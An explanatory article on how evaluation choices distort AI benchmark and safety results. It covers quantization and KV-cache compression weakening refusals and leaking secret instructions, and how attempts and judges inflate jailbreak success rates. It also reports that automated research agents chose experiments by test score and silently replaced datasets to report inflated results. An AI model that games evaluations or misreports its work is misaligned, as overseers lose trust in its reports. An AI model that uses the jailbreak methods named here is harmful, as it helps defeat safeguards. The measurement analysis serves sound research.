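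Developers often use a check that takes less compute, called KL divergence, which measures how far the compressed model's token probabilities have moved from the original's. Across all 69 versions, a larger divergence usually meant a lower score. Among versions close to the original, which most people would choose between, divergence rose with the number of flips but had no detectable relationship with the score. A low divergence is therefore good evidence that a model behaves like the original, but it does not show which of two close versions is better. Nikolić and colleagues work at ByteShape, which made at least one of the versions, so they have some interest in how people choose between them.

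Compression may change more decisions when inputs are longer. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller model, the share of decisions changed by 4-bit compression was about 1.2 percentage points higher for the longest quarter of inputs than for the shortest. The difference is modest and may not hold for inputs hundreds of pages long.

### Refusals after quantization

Accuracy benchmarks contain few harmful requests, so a model can stop refusing them without losing accuracy. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality fell by no more than 2 points or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods.

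The refusal rate fell most, by 68 points, in a GPTQ version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, while the model's quality score rose by 8.5 points. That score, BERTScore, measures how similar a text is to a reference, not how accurate it is, so a normal accuracy benchmark might have caught some of these failures.

Compression to higher precision caused much less trouble. Kadadekar tested 16 versions in three formats with roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight, and none of their refusal rates, as scored by a judge model, changed by more than 3 points. The tests used only English prompts, so the results may not hold for less widely used languages.

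*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that at 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a medical knowledge test fell by only 1.7%, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. According to the paper, this means the compressed model complied with about one in six of the requests that the original refused. But that is the net change, so if the compressed model also refused some requests that the original accepted, it complied with more than one in six.

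In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested whether changes in refusals are more than noise. Rerunning two of the 16-bit originals reproduced their text exactly, so Kaya used 8-bit copies as a second comparison. These copies predict text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of harmful requests. The changes nearly cancelled out, and the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 points. A count of changed refusals is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the overall rate has also moved.

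At 4 bits, the rate did move for two of the three models, in opposite directions:

- Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) before compression and 34.8% after. Of the 67 prompts where the label changed, 54 went from compliance to non-compliance. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.
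- Kaya made Qwen2.5-3B begin its replies with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. It continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time before compression and 24.2% after. With no forced opening, the compressed model showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts.

Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual random versions moved the rates by up to several points, but their average effect was almost zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the estimated shift, and halving them reduced Llama's drop from 10.3 points to 5.8. This is strong evidence that the particular pattern of rounding caused the shifts.

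A safety result for one 4-bit copy of a model may not apply to another. The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M shifted neither model in Kaya's tests, and in Kadadekar's it moved the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points. A claim that 4-bit compression does or does not weaken refusals is too broad unless it specifies the model and the format.

### Smaller caches and shorter prompts

Compressing the KV cache doesn't change a model's weights, but it can also change what the model refuses. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance when the cache was compressed.

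With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on one benchmark, but its perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by only 3%. A developer who checked only perplexity would probably have missed the lost refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so almost any test would have revealed the problem. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

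This metric counts refusals that a model loses but not ones that it gains. In the worked example, the equivalent figure is 7.5%, even though the model's accuracy fell by only half a point. Mistral's overall refusal rate may therefore have fallen by much less than 15.2%. Qwen's overall refusal rate clearly fell, from 63.2% to zero in one test with a 4-bit cache.

Most of these experiments simulated the compression. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen on real serving software with an 8-bit cache, it lost 7.1% or 30.3% of its refusals, depending on the 8-bit format. It had lost only 0.2% with the simulated 8-bit cache, so a simulation can make a method look safer than it is in use.

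*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested models that had been given two developer instructions, one about how to answer and one to keep the instructions secret. As the researchers compressed the cache, the models soon began to reveal the secret text when asked, though they mostly kept following the first instruction even under heavy compression. At the highest compression levels, leaks declined because the models had lost the text they were supposed to protect. Reporting only the leakage rate could therefore make the most damaged models look secure.

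Prompt compression can cause losses large enough to show up in accuracy. In *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed about half of the tokens from 250 school mathematics problems. They gave the original and shortened versions to LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words in parallel instead of writing from left to right.

| Which prompt led to a correct answer | Share of problems |
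|---|---|
| Both | 24.4% |
| Only the original | 27.6% |
| Only the compressed one | 1.2% |
| Neither | 46.8% |

Accuracy fell from 52.0% to 25.6%. The flip rate was 28.8%, with almost all flips from correct to incorrect, so the drop in accuracy reflected nearly all of the damage.

Other measures in the same paper look much better. LLaDA's reconstructions of the original problems from the compressed ones had a BERTScore of 0.94 out of 1, but a reconstruction can keep a problem's general meaning and still lose a number needed to solve it. The paper also reports "agreement", the share of all problems that a model solves with both the original and compressed prompts. Agreement was 24% for LLaDA and 22% for conventional language models in an earlier study, but these similar scores don't show that compression works equally well for both, because agreement depends partly on how many problems a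 model solves with the original prompt. Of the problems that LLaDA solved with the original prompt, it solved only 47% with the compressed one.

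## Choosing the subset, run, variant or setup after seeing results

The highest of several scores tends to be inflated by luck, and a short calculation gives the size of this effect. Choosing which tasks to count, or which software to run them with, can change a score much more.

### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose a developer has k equally good versions of a model and gives each one a test with N tasks. Each score is the true accuracy p plus an error, which is roughly normally distributed with standard error

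σ = √(p(1 − p)/N)

With 500 tasks and a true accuracy of 70%, σ is 2.05 percentage points. Measure the errors in units of σ, and let Φ(z) be the probability that one of them is below z. If the errors are independent, the probability that all k are below z is Φ(z)^k. This is the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

e_k = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

where φ is the normal bell curve. The best version's expected score is p + e_k σ.

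| Versions tested | e_k | Expected gain, 500 tasks at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points |

With ten versions, the best should score about 73%, even though none has a true success rate above 70%. Most of this gain comes from the first few versions. A test with four times as many tasks would halve the gain.

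These figures are too high for most real cases, because the versions usually answer the same tasks. If the test happens to be easy, every version benefits, and this has no effect on which one wins. Only the tasks on which the versions disagree matter. If any two of them disagree on a share d of the tasks, with one right and the other wrong, the expected gain over their average is

e_k × √(d/(2N))

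At 70% accuracy, versions with unrelated errors would disagree on 42% of tasks, and choosing the best of ten would add the 3.2 points shown in the table. The gain falls to about 1.7 points with the 11.5% flip rate from the compression example, and to about 0.6 points with the 1.31% rate that Kübler and colleagues found between two runs of one model with random sampling turned off.

Usually the versions are not equally good. If their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of τ, and their errors are independent, luck accounts for a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average. When τ is also 2.05 points, the best of ten versions leads by about 4.5 points, and half of that is luck. Releasing the winner is still a good decision. But the score that selected it is a poor estimate of its accuracy, and the developer could get a better one by testing it again on new tasks. (Repeated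 attempts also raise the measured success of attacks on a model's safeguards, but a real attacker may have many attempts too.)

### Leaving out some of the tasks

When a developer leaves tasks out, a reader can still work out limits for the full score. If the model scored s on n of the N tasks, the lowest possible full score assumes that it would have failed every omitted task, and the highest assumes that it would have solved them all:

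s × n/N ≤ full score ≤ s × n/N + (N − n)/N

Suppose a developer reports 75.1% on 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and explains that the other 23 would not run on its computers. The model solved 358 tasks, so its score on all 500 would be between 71.6% and 76.2%. Leaving out the 23 tasks could have raised the reported score by up to 3.5 points but lowered it by only about 1. If a competitor scored 74% on all 500 tasks, these numbers don't show which model did better.

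The reason for the omission doesn't change the limits, but it affects where the full score probably lies. If the developer excluded the tasks before running any model, the full score is probably close to 75%. It could be slightly lower, since software that is hard to install may also be hard to repair. If the model solved the omitted tasks half as often as the others, its full score would be 73.3%. If the developer dropped tasks because the model had failed them, the full score is the lower limit. A developer that uses the same 477 tasks for all its own models can still compare those models fairly with each other.

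When a paper leaves out more tasks, the limits on the full score become nearly useless. A score of 90% on a fifth of the tasks is compatible with any full score from 18% to 98%.

Scores on smaller subsets also vary more by chance. If the 500 tasks fall into ten categories of 50, the standard error for each category is 6.5 points. A model with a true accuracy of 70% in every category should score about 80% in its best category, and a developer could present that category as a particular strength. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that highlighting favourable subsets can make a model look good at everything.

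They point out that benchmark makers can introduce the same bias when they select tasks based on models' answers. If models A and B each solve half of all tasks, a test containing only tasks that A solves and B fails would give A 100% and B 0%. A less extreme case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. According to Wohnig and colleagues, its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model.

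Part of that disadvantage would disappear in a second run. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each question and the organisers keep only the ones it failed, it scores zero on those. A second test on the same questions would give it about 30%, even though it hadn't improved.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard based on public votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for how strong each model's opponents were. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of contests between the two.

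Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of contests between January and March 2025 and counted these private variants. They found 27 from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories.

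LMArena publishes ratings only for models that become publicly available. A developer could therefore test 27 variants, release the one with the highest rating, and leave the other 26 ratings unpublished. Singh and colleagues call this a best-of-N strategy and point out that it breaks the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that each rating is an unbiased estimate. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

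The size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates from simulations that testing ten variants gains about 100 points and testing 20 gains about 50. More variants should give a larger gain, so the two estimates must rest on different assumptions. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure comes from bell curves with an arbitrary width. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the gain to shrink towards zero as new votes arrive.

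The formula for the best of k versions helps judge between them. In evenly matched contests without ties, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected gain, best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

If the variants are equally good, the best of 50 should gain about 14 points after 3,000 votes, which is close to LMArena's estimate. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points in their ratings. Voting noise is much smaller, so nearly all of the spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

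Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, and a 17-point gap is indeed well within chance. But a developer that can choose between two ratings benefits from chance differences, because it will choose the higher one. With margins of this size, choosing between two identical copies gains only about 6 points on average.

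They then entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

LMArena defends private testing mainly by saying that it helps developers find the version people like most. This is a good argument for allowing the tests but a weaker one for keeping the losing scores private, because readers can't judge the winner's rating without knowing how many variants the developer tried.

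Fresh votes remove the bias only if the operator excludes the earlier votes from the rating. If a variant wins on its first 2,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more, a rating based on all 4,000 still contains half of the original bias from luck.

Singh and colleagues also believe that only some developers knew they could test many variants. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025.

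Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private result permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant early. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release. That should reduce the effect of luck on the final rating, but readers still can't see how many variants the developer rejected.

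### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Chatbot Arena. A few days later, LMArena said that the entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the Arena.

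More votes could not have corrected this rating, because the rated model was not the one most people would use. Arena now requires developers that put a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one on the site.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, told the Financial Times as he left the company that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes his explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

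Choosing a variant for each task after seeing the results can inflate the reported performance even when none of the scores are due to chance. Suppose one variant scores 90% on conversation and 60% on coding, while another scores 70% and 80%. Both average 75%. A table that takes the better score on each task would show 90% and 80%, an average of 85% that neither variant reaches.

LeCun's statement is strong evidence that something of this kind happened, since he held a senior position at Meta and was describing the company's own work. But he was leaving to start another company, and the quoted remarks don't identify the benchmarks or the size of the gains. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier attributed the gaps that appeared when others tried to replicate the results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Epoch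 AI did find such a difference when one hosting company ignored a reasoning setting, but differences between cloud services would not explain the customised entry on Chatbot Arena.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

A developer can also change the harness while keeping the model and tasks the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November 2026, but only with the Provider Adapter, the harness that uses the developer's own features for managing a model's memory (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

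In July 2026 the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest part of any history longer than 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The standard harness tests whether a model can learn a game when it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do this. The Provider Adapter tests the combination of a model and its developer's software, so a difference between two companies' scores may come from the software rather than the model.

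Giving every company's model the same harness can still favor some models. If the harness deletes stored reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning will see its performance drop more than a model trained to take notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features of the one it used for Claude. If it had, part of the difference between the two companies' standard scores would come from the interface.

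The choice of harness can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The standard score also measures progress better. It rose by 7.6 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the Provider Adapter score was already at 99.9% and could rise by only 0.1 points. Someone who saw only the Provider Adapter scores might conclude that the new model was no better at these games.

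ARC Prize said in September that its leaderboard would report both harnesses with clear labels. Its results page shows only one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, without naming the harness. GPT-5.6 is listed at 7.78%, from the standard harness, and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter. A reader who compares the two rows will be comparing scores from different harnesses, the mismatch that TNW criticised in coverage of the GPT-6 launch.

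ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that gave it still more help by letting it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no such tools. The testers didn't have a scratch pad either, so comparisons with the human baseline also depend on the harness.

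### Selection by automated research systems

Software can now run many experiments and select which to write up, so this selection no longer needs a person. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that use language models to plan experiments, write the code and draft a paper.

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and keep the test data for a single measurement at the end. If they instead choose between versions by test score, the final measurement becomes another best-of-k score.

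To find out whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues gave them an invented task that the language models could not have seen in training. Each item was a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject it. From each project's logs, the researchers took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then made a second set by reversing only the order of the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both sets.

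Each system made 200 choices from each set, ten for each of 20 projects.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them more. In about half of its choices from the reversed set, it picked the candidate with the best test score and the worst results on everything else.

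The experiment shows what the systems respond to but does not measure how much their published scores would be inflated. Real candidates rarely have test scores that run opposite to their validation scores. The test set here also had 10,000 items, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is 0.4 points, and picking the best of five equally good candidates would add less than half a point. The gain would be several times larger on a test with a few hundred items, and it would grow further if a system tried hundreds of candidates, which it can do overnight.

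Other choices had little to do with making results look better. When Luo and colleagues offered 20 datasets and asked for four, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easier datasets only when it could see the best previous score for each one. The easiest fifth of the datasets made up 47% of its selections with those scores and 18% without them. Neither system deliberately reported the more favourable of two metrics. Agent Laboratory sometimes reported only the metric that came first in its instructions, even when that metric made its results look worse.

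The systems also changed the data. In one experiment, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, so no method could legitimately score more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the full dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, and its papers did not always mention this.

Readers of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing this selection. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify which projects had selected their results by test score, as half of them had. Given only the paper, the model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time, and it detected 67% of the projects that had selected by test score, up from 32%. Preregistration would not require inspecting logs and code in this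 way, but it would have to cover the rule by which the system chooses what to report.

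## How attack success rates change with attempts, judges and prompts

Safety results can also depend on the number of attempts. Companies and researchers attack models to find weaknesses in their safeguards, a practice called red teaming, and often summarise the results as an attack success rate. Some define this rate as the share of attempts that succeed, and others as the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds.

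These ways of counting can give very different numbers for the same event. In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to break the safeguards of AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a researcher has to specify:

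- a success criterion, which states exactly which outputs count as harmful;
- a population of requests, which the tested requests are supposed to represent;
- the conditions, including the model's settings, what the attacker can see or change, and how many attempts count.

In an experiment, a judge stands in for the criterion and a list of prompts for the population. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates can show which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate accurately measures its own probability ("measurement validity").

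They illustrate the first test with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. More patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Confidence intervals don't fix this either, since they describe only sampling error.

An attack success rate can be precisely defined and still not measure safety. For example, a researcher could define a harmful output as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers' definitions of the rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation, so readers can't tell whether two rates are comparable.

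### The number of attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Attempts (K) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 90 | 8.6% | 60% | 99% |
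| 392 | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that an attack success rate can rise steeply with more attempts, even when the chance of success per attempt stays the same.

The last row comes from a real comparison in a 2023 paper, which reported that its new attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older attack, GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Generation Exploitation had 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG had one. The newer attack may be better, but we can't tell from these numbers. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts.

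An attack should also beat simply repeating the request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks, each given roughly 50 attempts per request, with a baseline that sent each request once without an attack. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline scored 31% and the best attack 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, also without an attack, and got at least one apparent success on 83% of them. Most of the 17 attacks had scored below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two groups used different judges and Chouldechova and colleagues chose settings that favour repetition. Even so, extra attempts probably explain much of the attacks' lead over the original baseline.

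The formula assumes that every request is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose model C has a 1% chance of failing on any attempt, whatever the request, while model D always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the others. Both have an attack success rate of 1% after one attempt. After 90 attempts, C's rate is about 60% and D's is still 1%. Using the average p in the formula therefore gives an upper limit, which the true rate reaches only if all requests are equally hard.

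The success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 under 49 settings, the average single-attempt rate stayed at around 20% under most of them. The rate for the best of 49 attempts varied much more, because some settings gave a small chance of success to many requests that otherwise had almost none.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. On Vicuna, the Rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one. When both attacks were limited to five responses per request, Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%.

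The limit may not explain the whole reversal, because Nguyen and colleagues also cut Rewriting from five separate searches to one. DeepInception's result fits the point that some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have raised its success rate to about 85%.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss real successes and can also raise false alarms, counting a harmless response as a success. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

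TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on each of two systems, E and F, and the judge detects 90% of the successes on each. The judge's false alarm rate is 5% on E and 20% on F, perhaps because F tends to discuss a harmful topic at length before declining to help.

| Per 1,000 responses | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 100 |
| Real successes detected | 90 | 90 |
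| False alarms among the 900 failures | 45 | 180 |
| Measured attack success rate | 13.5% | 27.0% |

F appears twice as vulnerable as E, although the two are equally safe. When real successes are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate, as they do for F.

A judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to have different attack success rates, even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each system and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

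In tests of one attack, its developers found that both of their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. They also tested the attack on two later Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so which model appeared more vulnerable depended on the judge.

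An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system F this gives (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 10%. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes. If the evaluator estimated the false alarm rate at 15% instead of 20%, the answer would be 16%. The evaluator therefore needs a fairly large sample of responses with reliable human labels.

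Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third is the language model Qwen3-30B, applying the written rules of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. Qwen3-30B labels whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise the two ratings are rescaled to a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.

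The table gives the share of 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models) that each judge counted as successes.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
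| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The attack labelled "low-resource languages" ranks first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses to this attack and found that 31 only repeated the request in English. Keyword matching wrongly classed those 31 as successes because they contained no refusal, although they gave no help.

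It is less clear which judge is right about the other attacks. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3 found 56. Nobody labelled the responses independently, so the difference could come from the judges' errors or from different definitions of success.

Nguyen and colleagues list several other limits. They ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance. They did not check Qwen3's accuracy as a judge, and they could not fully establish which responses each judge had scored. Qwen3-30B also helped carry out two of the attacks, PAP and PAIR. PAP has the highest rate when Qwen3 is the judge, so part of its lead may come from the model's preference for text it helped write. These limits are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 96.0% against 2.7%, but they leave the middle of the ranking uncertain. Larger commercial models might also behave differently.

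A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of failed responses as successes, and its errors were independent, it would count 39.5% of requests as successes after checking 50 failed responses to each.

### Requests that are not harmful

An attack success rate will mislead if the requests are harmless, even if the responses are counted perfectly. The 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten in each of 16 categories. When sent once with no attack, they were counted as successes 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories.

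Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many did not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They then checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Several only asked whether the model was able to do something. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Because only one of the ten requests clearly called for a refusal, that rate is weak evidence of whether the models follow the policy.

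If a share h of the requests is harmless and the model answers all of those, the measured rate is

h + (1 − h) × α

where α is now the success rate on the harmful requests. With h at 30%, a model with an α of 5% scores 33.5% and one with an α of 10% scores 37%. The harmless requests inflate both rates and make a twofold difference in safety look minor. They also reward over-refusal, since a model could lower its rate by declining ordinary questions. The 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from plain repetition has the same flaw, because they used the same 160 requests.

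Even when every request is harmful, differences in difficulty distort comparisons between categories. If one category contains blatant requests and another contains subtle ones, a higher rate in the second does not mean that the model is weaker on that topic. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such comparisons reasonable if the requests are a sample of what users send, because the rates then describe how often each problem arises in practice.

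Developers also select requests in ways that change the rate. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.2 on a standard jailbreak test after removing the requests that all its models had handled safely. This makes differences between models easier to see, but it raises every model's failure rate. If a model failed on 10 of 300 requests and the developer dropped 200 that no model had failed on, the model's failure rate would rise from 3.3% to 10%.

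The fixed jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of attacks generated to defeat earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, those models' lower scores are expected. The improvement from one model to the next is probably smaller than the difference in scores, just as Humanity's Last Exam put the models used to build it at a disadvantage. However, OpenAI took half the attacks from a system it had not used in training Astra, which helps to show that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

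### Opposite incentives for attackers and developers

A further experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much these choices can change the success rate for one model. They sent Llama 2 the 50 requests with no attack. After one attempt per request, the success rate was 0% with all three judges. After 100 attempts, it was 50% with Qwen3 as the judge, 80% with the classifier and 100% with keyword matching.

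A developer could report the 0% to present the model as safe, and a researcher could report the 100% to present it as broken. Nguyen and colleagues read the responses themselves and put the figure at about 42%, though they call this an informal estimate based on one person's judgement. The 50% also calls for some caution, because a judge that checked all 100 responses to each request could produce that figure with a false alarm rate of 0.7% per response, even if the model never gave any harmful help.

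Lenient judges, many attempts and easy requests all raise the reported success rate, which benefits people who publish a new attack. Developers benefit from a low rate, and so from single attempts and judges that miss successes. These choices can also have practical reasons, since keyword matching is simple and takes little compute, and a single attempt is the natural way to run most benchmarks. Given these incentives, a reader can start by checking the judge and the number of attempts in an attack paper, and the number of attempts in a developer's report.

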